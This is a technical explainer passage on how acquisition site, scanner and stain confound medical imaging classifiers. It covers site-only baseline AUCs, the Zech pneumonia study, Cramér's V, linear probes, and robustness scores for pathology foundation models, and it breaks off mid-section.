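| EATD | Mandarin | 162 | 30 | 19% |
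| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin | 87 | 11 | 13% |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin | 88 | 10 | 11% |

Pairing each of the 150 speakers with depression with each of the 440 without gives 66,000 pairs. In 39,592 of them, the depressed speaker comes from the collection with the higher prevalence, and in 12,808 both speakers come from the same collection. Counting each same-collection pair as half, the baseline AUC from collection alone is (39,592 + 6,404) / 66,000, or 0.697.

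### Comparing the baseline with a model

Polak and colleagues warn against treating the baseline as an upper limit on a model's AUC or subtracting it from that AUC. For hospitals A and B, the site alone gives an AUC of 0.76, the shadow alone 0.80 and both together 0.89. The difference of 0.13 between 0.89 and 0.76 does not measure how well the model reads the shadow. It is better to compare the model's pooled AUC, 0.89, with its AUC within each hospital, 0.80.

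The baseline is most useful when a model barely beats it or falls short of it. Polak and colleagues trained simple classifiers on six different numerical descriptions of the recordings. In pooled cross-validation the AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, and five of the six were below the baseline of 0.697. A model could still reach such a score by detecting depression, so they also held out each collection in turn. The AUC then fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

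The researchers shuffled the labels within each collection to test whether the classifiers could exploit differences in prevalence. Shuffling removes any link between voice and depression but leaves each collection's prevalence unchanged. Pooled cross-validation still scored higher than the held-out test, by 0.003 for the three Mandarin collections (baseline 0.567), 0.023 after they added the English one (0.621) and 0.060 with all five (0.697). The gap grew with the baseline, although three overlapping groups of collections are too few to estimate a relationship.

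The developer should calculate the baseline on the test data as well as the training data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain MRI scans in which the images without tumours come from a different source than the images with them. A simple classifier that read only the files' metadata scored 0.959 at predicting which scans showed tumours. On a set of chest X-rays, the same method scored 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool but 0.496, no better than chance, on the official test images. A model trained on those X-rays could still learn the shortcut, but using it would not raise the model's score on the official test. In the brain scans, the shortcut works in both the training and test data, so using it would raise the test score.

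When a dataset does not record the site, the developer can also use file metadata in its place. When a dataset records acquisition variables such as scanner, department, view and year, the developer can repeat the calculation for each one.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known use of a site-only baseline is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the NIH Clinical Center, and a hospital network run by Indiana University.

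| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled pneumonia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues split the Mount Sinai and NIH patients into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all the Indiana images for external tests. They trained neural networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. They added the site-only baseline only after outside review.

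The published counts are enough to reproduce this AUC. Mount Sinai has 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the two training systems, so *a* is 0.915. It has 27,881 of the 138,648 other images, so *b* is 0.201, and the formula gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 (95% confidence interval 0.855 to 0.866), but they scored the rule only on the test images. Their accuracy figures imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images were labeled pneumonia, slightly more than in the full data. With that prevalence, the formula gives 0.860.

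The networks' AUCs on each test set were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Site-only rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.861 | 0.500 |

The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. As with hospitals A and B, the pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in clinical data, gives a formula that helps calculate how much those comparisons contribute. The overall AUC is an average over four kinds of pair, weighted by how often each occurs. Two kinds compare patients within one hospital,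 and two compare patients across hospitals.

In the pooled test set, about 74% of the pairs match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy patient from NIH, and only about 25% match two patients from the same system. Given the AUCs within each hospital, the network must have ranked at least about 98% of the Mount Sinai–NIH pairs correctly to reach an overall AUC of 0.931. Most of that AUC therefore comes from comparing patients at different hospitals, which doctors don't need to do.

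The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.862 on the pooled test set, almost the same as the site-only rule. A pooled test set can thus inflate the score of a model that could not have learned which hospital has more disease. In this case, perhaps the NIH patients looked healthier. Adding the Indiana images to the pooled test set did not expose the problem, since the AUC of the network trained on both hospital systems rose slightly, to 0.934.

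The gap also appears in the false alarm rate. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose the threshold at which the network would detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The network trained on both systems flagged 29% of healthy patients in the pooled test set, but when each hospital system was tested separately, it flagged 55% at Mount Sinai, 77% at NIH and 77% at Indiana. A hospital that bought the model based on the pooled figure would get about twice as many false alarms as it expected, or more.

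### What the drop at Indiana means

The network's AUC of 0.815 at Indiana was as good as its AUC within Mount Sinai and better than its AUC within NIH. It therefore appears to have ranked X-rays from a new hospital system about as well as those from the hospitals it was trained on. The fall from 0.931 on the pooled test set seems to reflect a pooled score that was too high, not a failure to work elsewhere. The network's AUC at Indiana was also higher than that of either network trained on one system, so adding a second system's data did no visible harm there.

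Zech and colleagues compared internal and external test performance five times and found a significant drop in three. In two of those, the network was trained at one hospital system and tested at another. AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, and from 0.802 to 0.717 for the reverse. Learned differences in prevalence between hospitals cannot explain either drop, because each network saw only one hospital system in training. The networks may have relied on differences between departments or performed worse on unfamiliar images, or the patients and labels may have differed.

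The three sources labelled their reports differently. At Indiana, curators read the radiologists' reports. NIH used a program with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained their own program on 405 reports they had labelled by hand, counting a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. According to the preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), this program found 34 of 41 positive reports in a test and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 negative ones. Errors of that size would produce a prevalence of about 9% at a hospital with no pneumonia at all, so they can't explain 34.2%. Counting possible pneumonia as positive could explain more of it.

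Differences between the patients could also explain why a larger share of images was labeled as pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at Indiana. About 80% of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded machine type came from portable machines, which are used for bedridden patients, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai probably had both a higher rate of pneumonia and a looser label for it, and the site-only baseline can't separate the two effects.

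The networks' probabilities were also wrong at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues plotted the observed frequency of pneumonia against the predicted probability, where a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. The Mount Sinai network's probabilities were far too high at NIH (slope 0.047), and the NIH network's were far too low at Mount Sinai (slope 10.4).

### Scanners within one hospital

A baseline of 0.861 matters only if a network can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. When they divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal token that marks left or right was an especially strong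 clue, but the network could identify the hospital system without it.

Zech's blog post about the study, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, describes a pneumonia network trained on NIH images that put one X-ray in the top 2.5% for pneumonia risk. A heat map showed that the lower edges of the image raised the prediction the most, while two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung lowered it. The patient did have pneumonia, so the prediction counted as a success.

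The researchers also studied portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department. Another network correctly identified which of the two each of 6,254 test images came from. The researchers discovered only after checking images by hand that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

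Zech and colleagues present the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the wards and the emergency department as an example of confounding within a single hospital. The difference is statistically significant (*P* < 0.001), but department alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of only about 0.51, so a network that recognised the department perfectly could gain almost nothing in AUC. The AUC is this low because the wards supplied 28,841 of the images and the emergency department only 2,235, and the wards account for similar shares of the pneumonia images (94%) and the others (92%). Intensive care and outpatient scanners, which the paper suggests as another example, could differ much more.

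Some of these clues, like chest drains, may work in every hospital. Zech points out in the post that a model associating portable machines with pneumonia may do well in external tests without using any information from the lungs.

### Moving the disease between hospitals

The comparisons so far reflect differences in patients, machines and labels as well as in prevalence. To isolate prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts from the same data. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with 1,000 cases of pneumonia in total and equal prevalence in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how many of the cases came from each hospital. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on new patients with the same mix and on the Indiana images. The site-only AUCs below are calculated from the formula.

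| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Site-only AUC | Network's internal AUC | Network's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal across hospitals, the network did as well at Indiana as on patients from the hospitals it was trained on. As cases became concentrated in one hospital, the internal AUC rose and the external AUC fell. The first and last rows have the same baseline but different internal AUCs, so the baseline measures how much information the site offers, but not how much a network gains from it.

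The rise in the internal AUC is well supported. The preprint's 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.885 to 0.914 for the most skewed cohort and 0.707 to 0.772 for the balanced one. The fall at Indiana is much less certain. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so moving a single one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by 0.026. The confidence intervals for the external AUCs overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819 respectively. The researchers tested whether each network did worse at Indiana than on its own hospitals' patients, and found that all four networks from skewed cohorts did. They did not test whether those four did worse at Indiana than the balanced network. All four had lower AUCs there, but they were tested on the same 39 pneumonia images, so the four results are not independent.

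The fall may have another cause. In the most skewed cohort, 990 of the 1,000 cases came from one hospital, so the network was trained on few examples of pneumonia from anywhere else. It might therefore perform worse at Indiana even if it made no use of site.

### Cramér's V

Many statisticians would reach for a measure of association instead of an AUC. The usual one for two categorical variables is *Cramér's V*, which *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, defines as

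$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\cdot\min(k-1,\,r-1)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of columns and rows in the table of site against label. The chi-squared statistic χ² measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if site and label were unrelated. It is the sum over all cells of the squared difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

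In the most skewed cohort, 99% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital, and the site-only AUC is 0.76. That hospital has 990 pneumonia patients and 9,010 others, while the other hospital has 10 and 9,990. If site and disease were unrelated, each hospital would have 500 and 9,500, so every count is off by 490. Chi-squared is 1,011, and V is √(1,011 / 20,000), or 0.22. Under a guideline from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so a developer who looked only at V might conclude that the site hardly matters.

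V is small because the disease is rare. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, explain that V can reach 1 in a table of two rows and two columns only if the row and column shares match. Here, half of the patients come from each hospital but only 5% have pneumonia. Even if every case came from one hospital, that hospital would still have 9,000 healthy patients. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives the maximum. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, *q* the share from the high-prevalence site, and *p* is no larger than *q*, it is

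$$V_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

which is 0.229 for this cohort. The actual V is 98% of the maximum.

A little algebra connects V to the site-only baseline for two sites:

$$V=(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The site-only AUC depends only on *a* − *b*, while V also depends on how common the disease is and how the patients are divided between the sites. If a developer balances the classes in the most skewed cohort by keeping all 1,000 pneumonia patients and a random 1,000 of the others, the site-only AUC remains 0.76, but V rises from 0.22 to 0.58.

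The same thing makes V hard to compare between datasets, as the figures for the examples so far show. The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of disease at the high-prevalence site divided by the odds at the other site.

| Dataset | Site-only AUC | Cramér's V | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A and B | 0.76 | 0.38 | 21 |
| Most skewed cohort | 0.76 | 0.22 | 110 |
| Cohorts with 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.18 | 9.8 |
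| All Mount Sinai and NIH images | 0.86 | 0.49 | 43 |
| Mount Sinai wards and emergency department | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.4 |

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) uses Cramér's V to measure the strength of spurious correlations in nine datasets. The values range from 0.87 for a set of bird photographs to 0.0004 for the Camelyon17 tissue images. A value that close to zero means that hospital and label are almost unrelated in that version of Camelyon17. Intermediate values are hard to compare across datasets unless the labels are about equally common in each one.

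Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that V should not be used for this purpose in two-by-two tables, because it measures how close two events are to being the same event. In their example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated ones, yet V is only 0.23. They prefer Cole's coefficient, which divides the association by the largest value possible given the totals, and Yule's Q, which is the odds ratio minus 1 divided by the odds ratio plus 1. Cole's coefficient is 0.83 and Yule's Q is 0.86 for the smallpox data, and both are 0.98 for the most skewed cohort.

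The two coefficients can also mislead a model developer in the opposite direction. Suppose one hospital supplies all of the diseased patients and 95% of the healthy ones. Both coefficients are then exactly 1, but the site-only AUC is just 0.525 because knowing the hospital barely helps separate sick patients from healthy ones.

The site-only AUC is the right measure for judging a model's AUC, since both compare the same pairs of patients. The odds ratio is more useful for judging how far recognising the site could change one patient's probability. Cramér's V can still help screen many acquisition variables quickly, or handle labels with several diagnoses, provided the developer also reads the table of counts, as *Metric Hub* recommends.

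The table of counts is still necessary, because a summary over all patients can miss confounding at a small site. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them diseased, with only 20 patients from a specialist clinic, all diseased, and the same prevalence at every other site. The site-only AUC would be 0.51, but a model that recognises the clinic's scanner could predict disease with near certainty for almost everyone scanned on the same make of machine.

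## Checking whether the input reveals where it was acquired

A high site-only baseline is a problem only if the model can tell the sites apart. The second check is therefore to train a classifier to predict the site from the input, without using the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues did this with chest X-rays, and their network identified the hospital system almost without error.

### Predicting the site

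To check whether the images carry information about the site, a developer can train a new network to predict the site from them and test it on new patients. Many developers, however, build on an existing network, which turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the diagnosis from those numbers.

To check an existing network, the developer fits a *linear probe*. The network stays unchanged, and a simple classifier predicts the site from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If it predicts the site well, a diagnostic classifier fitted to the same embeddings can pick up the site just as easily. A low score is less informative, because a more complex classifier might still predict the site. The site may also remain visible in the pixels, so further training the network on the diagnosis could bring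 that information back into the embedding.

A classifier's accuracy at identifying the site should be compared with that of always guessing the most common site, which can be much higher than one divided by the number of sites. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, fitted linear classifiers to the embeddings of chest X-rays from 18 public *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on many images and reused for many tasks. On average, the classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of the X-rays. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would be right for 31.9%, compared with 6.7% for picking one of the 15 at random. For the institution, out of 37, the classifiers' accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one. The classifiers made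 79% fewer errors than this kind of guessing for the manufacturer, but only 33% fewer for the institution. Only a few of the 18 models were built for chest X-rays. Others were trained on photographs, tissue slides or retinal images, and the averages weight all the models equally.

Some studies instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each site. Guessing then gives an expected score of one divided by the number of sites.

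### Splitting the data by patient

Most patients go to only one hospital, so a probe that recognises a patient can predict the hospital without detecting anything about the scanner. Suppose a patient at hospital A has five X-rays, four in the training set and one in the test set. The probe may match the fifth X-ray to the others by the shape of the ribs or a pacemaker. All of a patient's images should therefore be in the same set.

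Tissue slides make this harder, because developers cut each slide into many small patches that share the same stain. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 10 patches from each of 200 slides and used five-fold cross-validation. They do not state whether they kept patches from the same slide together. If they split the patches at random, then for each test patch, about seven of the other nine patches from its slide would be in the training data, and the probe could score well by recognizing the slide instead of the medical center.

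Public datasets do not always include the information needed for a proper split. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, had to split collections of blood-cell images by image because patient identifiers were not consistently available. A developer who lacks this information should treat the probe's accuracy as an upper estimate.

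Where patient identifiers exist, the developer can test for leakage by shuffling the site labels between patients, so that all images of one patient share the same false site, and refitting the probe. Its accuracy should fall to chance. If it stays higher, the probe is using features of individual patients.

A probe can also predict the hospital from differences between the patients, even if the scanners are identical. In the earlier example, a probe that detected the disease perfectly and assigned the sick to hospital A and the healthy to hospital B would be right for A's 300 diseased patients and B's 980 healthy ones, or 64% of the 2,000. Fitting the probe only to healthy patients, with similar ages and sexes at each site, avoids this.

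### What identifies the site

Several steps between the patient and the stored file leave traces of where an image was acquired. The developer can find out which steps matter by changing one aspect of the images at a time and refitting the probe.

| Source | Trace in the data | Change to make before refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and reconstruction | Noise texture, sharpness | Use only small patches from inside the body |
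| Compression and export | Block patterns, inverted or rescaled brightness | Save every image with the same settings |
| Markers and text | Letters, metal tokens, black borders | Mask the edges |
| Positioning | View, extent of the scanned region | Keep one view and crop to the same anatomy |
| Tissue staining | Colour, contrast | Convert to greyscale |
| Faults of one device | Streaks, rings, dead sensors | Compare units of the same model |

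Often no single change will lower the accuracy much, because the remaining traces are enough on their own.

Three slices (cross-sectional images) from a head CT scan can be enough for a small neural network to tell which manufacturer made the scanner. Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020), in *Name that manufacturer*, collected 782 head scans from two Boston hospitals, half from General Electric scanners and half from Siemens, with similar patient ages and sexes in each half. They resampled the scans to the same slice thickness and resolution, and gave the networks three randomly chosen slices from each scan. On 162 held-out scans, two groups of five networks averaged 98.1% and 98.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. No network mistook a Siemens scan for a General Electric one.

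Biondetti and colleagues suspect differences in noise from scanner settings, reconstruction or later processing, but did not isolate the cause. Their own preparation of the scans might have contributed. When a scan had no 5 mm series, they interpolated one from thinner slices, which would help identify the manufacturer if one manufacturer's scans needed this more often.

The difference between the machines also affected lesion detection. The researchers placed artificial round lesions in half of the scans and trained networks only on the General Electric scans. Even with large, easy lesions, the networks raised false alarms on about 34% of the lesion-free Siemens scans, against 2% of the General Electric ones. Because the networks had never seen a Siemens scan, the false alarms came from acquisition shift rather than a learned shortcut.

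Two machines of the same make and model can also be told apart. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied four units of the same photoacoustic scanner model, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that the absorbed light produces. Tests in water showed differences in sensor noise, in the signal from the probe's membrane, and in the laser's energy at each wavelength. Images from patients showed further differences. One unit had four broken sensors and produced ring-shaped noise, and in another, every eighth sensor recorded its signal slightly too early.

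Bender and colleagues corrected the known faults, which brought the two devices' clusters much closer together on a plot of the main variations between images. Networks trained on the corrected images still distinguished the devices with an AUC of 1.0, even from tissue alone, without the area above the skin where the streaks were most visible. With a single wavelength, the AUC fell to 0.89 for patches of 6 by 6 mm and to 0.74 for patches of 3 by 3 mm, about 1% of the image. With all wavelengths, the AUC for the smallest patches was still 0.98, perhaps because the lasers' energy profiles differ. The images came from two clinical studies, so operators and patients may have differed along with the devices.

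Plots like these are therefore a poor substitute for the classifier. A developer should also record each machine's serial number, because this problem would not have been visible from the model name alone.

Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries, using data from two devices, and varied how strongly disease and device were correlated in the training data. With no correlation, the networks did about equally well on both devices. With a moderate correlation, the AUC fell steadily as the correlation in the test data weakened or reversed. With a perfect correlation, the networks' predictions depended only on the device.

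### Stain and scanner in pathology

Images of tissue slides carry traces of the laboratory as well as the scanner. Laboratories dye thin slices of tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink, but the recipes and timings vary between laboratories.

To compare the effects of stain and scanner, a developer needs images of the same tissue in different combinations of the two. The PLISM dataset has 91 slide images, one for each combination of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used it to test the embeddings of seven pathology foundation models. Each patch was compared with 256 candidates from another combination, one of which showed the same spot in the tissue. The closest candidate was the correct one 75% to 98% of the time when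 only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% of the time when only the stain differed. Stain therefore seems to change the embedding more, but part of the gap arises because different stains require neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

Other data suggest that the differences come from the scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots the Phikon-v2 model's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Three of the hospitals used the same make of scanner, and their patches formed a single cloud. The other two each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clouds. Clusters in these embeddings matched the hospitals moderately well and had no relation to whether a patch contained cancer.

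In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a collection that would allow separate probes for the effects of staining and scanner. They cut serial sections from one tumour block for each of 14 diagnoses, sent them to 30 hospital laboratories for staining, and scanned the returned slides on three machines.

### Pathology foundation models

Pathology classifiers are now usually built on foundation models, so any site information in a foundation model's embeddings is available to every classifier that uses them. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that training rewards these models for representing any recurring structure in the images, including the effects of stains and scanners.

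de Jong and colleagues tested ten such models on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. They chose five cancer types and five medical centres so that every centre supplied at least three of the cancers. Using the embeddings from Phikon-v2, a linear classifier identified the centre for 99% of patches and the cancer type for 83%. For another model, UNI, the figures were 96% and 71%. Always guessing the commonest class would score 25% on either task.

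They also examined whether the centre contributed to the mistakes. A *nearest-neighbour classifier* gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar embeddings. For each misclassified patch, de Jong and colleagues looked at the neighbours with the wrong label, using only the two cancers with slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

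### The Robustness Index

Probes identify the centre almost perfectly for nearly all of these models, so probe scores barely distinguish one model from another. de Jong and colleagues therefore introduced the *Robustness Index*, which measures whether a patch's nearest neighbours depend more on biology or on the centre. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its centre. A value above 1 means that biology dominates. Virchow2 was the only model above 1, with a score of 1.2, while UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

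A later version of the index leaves out neighbours that share both the biology and the centre, since their closeness could be due to either. It also leaves out those that share neither. If SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from other centres, and OS the number with other biology from the same centre, added up over all patches, then

$$\text{Robustness Index}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

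The score ranges from 0, where the centre determines everything, to 1, where biology does. A small example has two patches with ten neighbours each.

| Neighbours | Patch 1: tumour, hospital A | Patch 2: normal, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis, same hospital | 4 | 5 |
| Same diagnosis, other hospital (SO) | 2 | 4 |
| Other diagnosis, same hospital (OS) | 3 | 1 |
| Other diagnosis, other hospital | 1 | 0 |

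Fifteen of the 20 neighbours share the diagnosis and 13 share the hospital, so the original index is 15/13, or 1.15. The later index counts only the 6 that share just the diagnosis and the 4 that share just the hospital, so it is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.60. If each patch had another 40 neighbours with the same diagnosis and hospital, the original index would fall to 55/53, or 1.04, while the later one would stay at 0.60.

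The value for a random arrangement depends on the dataset. With *C* equally common diagnoses at each of *M* equally large centres, it is (*M* − 1)/(*M* + *C* − 2). For two diagnoses, this is 0.5 with two centres and 0.8 with five. Scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different compositions, and 0.5 is not always the point where biology starts to dominate.

Grisi and colleagues found a further weakness. On patches from the Camelyon collections, most of the nearest neighbours shared both the diagnosis and the centre, so only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model, contributed to the index at all. They propose a score for each patch instead. It compares the average distance to the five nearest OS patches, *d*<sub>OS</sub>, with the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, *d*<sub>SO</sub>:

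$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}$$

Virchow2, one of the two best of 20 pathology models on Camelyon, had a median margin of 0.2. At that margin, patches from the same centre with the wrong diagnosis are 1.5 times as far away as patches from other centres with the right diagnosis. But 13% of Virchow2's patches had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99% for the worst model, Hibou-L.

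The new margin ranked the models almost as the Robustness Index did (rank correlation 0.95). A nearest-neighbour probe for the centre ranked them in nearly the reverse order (−0.95). A developer choosing between models could therefore get much the same order by reversing the probe's ranking, although the margins also identify which patches are at risk.

### PathoROB and newer scores

The later version of the index comes from PathoROB, a public benchmark. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025) and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. PathoROB contains about 100,000 patches covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, linear probes on 20 foundation models identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, and none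 of the models was free of robustness problems. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

In one of the researchers' examples, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. This is the opposite of hospital C's problem, because here the site lowered a sick patient's estimated risk.

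Scores have risen since. Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, further trained ten existing models to make them less sensitive to stain and scanner. The 2026 study that used PLISM did the same for seven models, using a method called SPECTRA. The table shows the average index over three PathoROB datasets.

| Model | Original | After Waiv's method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | – |
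| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |

SPECTRA used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, so its scores may be slightly inflated. Scores also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The original Phikon-v2, for example, scored 0.77 on oesophageal cancer and 0.02 on Camelyon.

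The hospital can be identifiable even when the index is high. Grisi and colleagues measured an index of 0.84 for GenBio-PathFM on Camelyon, the highest of the 20 models, but their probe still identified the centre with a balanced accuracy of 93%. A probe cannot show whether a classifier uses this information.

### Scale, varied data and text

BIFOLD reports that the best results on PathoROB came from larger models trained on more diverse data and from models trained on images paired with text. The rank correlation between robustness and the amount of training data was 0.69.

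Larger models are more robust on average, but a developer can't infer a particular model's robustness from its size. Phikon-v2 is larger and newer than Phikon, but de Jong and colleagues found it less robust (0.74 against 0.84). Grisi and colleagues measured a median margin of −0.44 for Hibou-L and −0.09 for the smaller Hibou-B. In Filiot and colleagues' tests, H0-mini and the much larger H-Optimus-0 both scored 0.81.

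Training a model to match images to pathologists' descriptions should favour biology, because the descriptions mention the tumour and rarely the stain. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on whole slides of skin, breast and lung tissue. The two trained with text, CONCH and KEEP, had embeddings less organised by centre than the four trained on images alone. In Grisi and colleagues' tests, CONCH tied with Virchow2 for the best median margin, but MUSK, also trained with text, had a median margin of only 0.04. The centre could still be predicted from CONCH's embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 95%. The models also differ in size and training data, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of text.

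Controlled experiments are easier with general-purpose vision models, which developers also use for medical images. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that such models represent photographs as similar partly because of the camera or the compression settings. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, investigated why. They recompressed the training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, using 22 JPEG settings, and trained networks to recognise the categories. In some versions they chose the setting at random, and in others they gave each category its own setting and applied it to a fixed share of that category's images.

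A linear probe on the trained network could barely identify the settings when they were random, but its accuracy rose as the link between category and setting grew stronger. The probe also got better at identifying the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated, so a network that learns to use one trace apparently becomes sensitive to others too.

The results suggest that more data will not remove the signal if acquisition and content remain linked. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more about compression and cameras than networks trained on the smaller 1,000-category version. Compression and category are also slightly more correlated in ImageNet-21k (Cramér's V of 0.067 against 0.047). In models trained on captioned photographs, camera settings interfered more with recognition when they were more strongly linked to the subject of the photograph, although the probe results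 were less clear.

Pathology archives contain such links. Each source-site code in TCGA stands for one combination of institution and cancer type, so the code alone determines the cancer type. The parallel is imperfect because most pathology foundation models learn without labels or captions, and because Midnight-12k, trained only on TCGA, is more robust than several models trained on other data.

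## Testing whether the trained model uses that information

A probe can recover the scanner from an embedding even if the diagnostic model doesn't use that information. Most networks end by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight and adding up the results, and the numbers that identify the scanner may have weights close to zero.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, found that linear probes can recover a patient's sex about equally well from a network that relies on it and from one that relies on it far less. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. In one training set of 10,000 images, all but 25 of the patients with fluid were women and all but 25 of the others were men. In another, men and women had fluid equally often. For one type of network, the probes recovered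 sex with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91 after training on the two sets. On balanced test data, however, the network from the skewed set classified only 26% of images correctly in its worst group (the combination of sex and diagnosis with the lowest accuracy), while the other network did much better.

### Comparing the weights

One way to look for use is to compare the weights for the diagnosis with the weights for the scanner. Write *z* for the embedding. The model's score for the diagnosis is *w*·*z* plus a constant, where *w* is a list of weights, and a linear probe for the scanner has its own list *v*. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) measures the angle between the two lists:

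$$\cos(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

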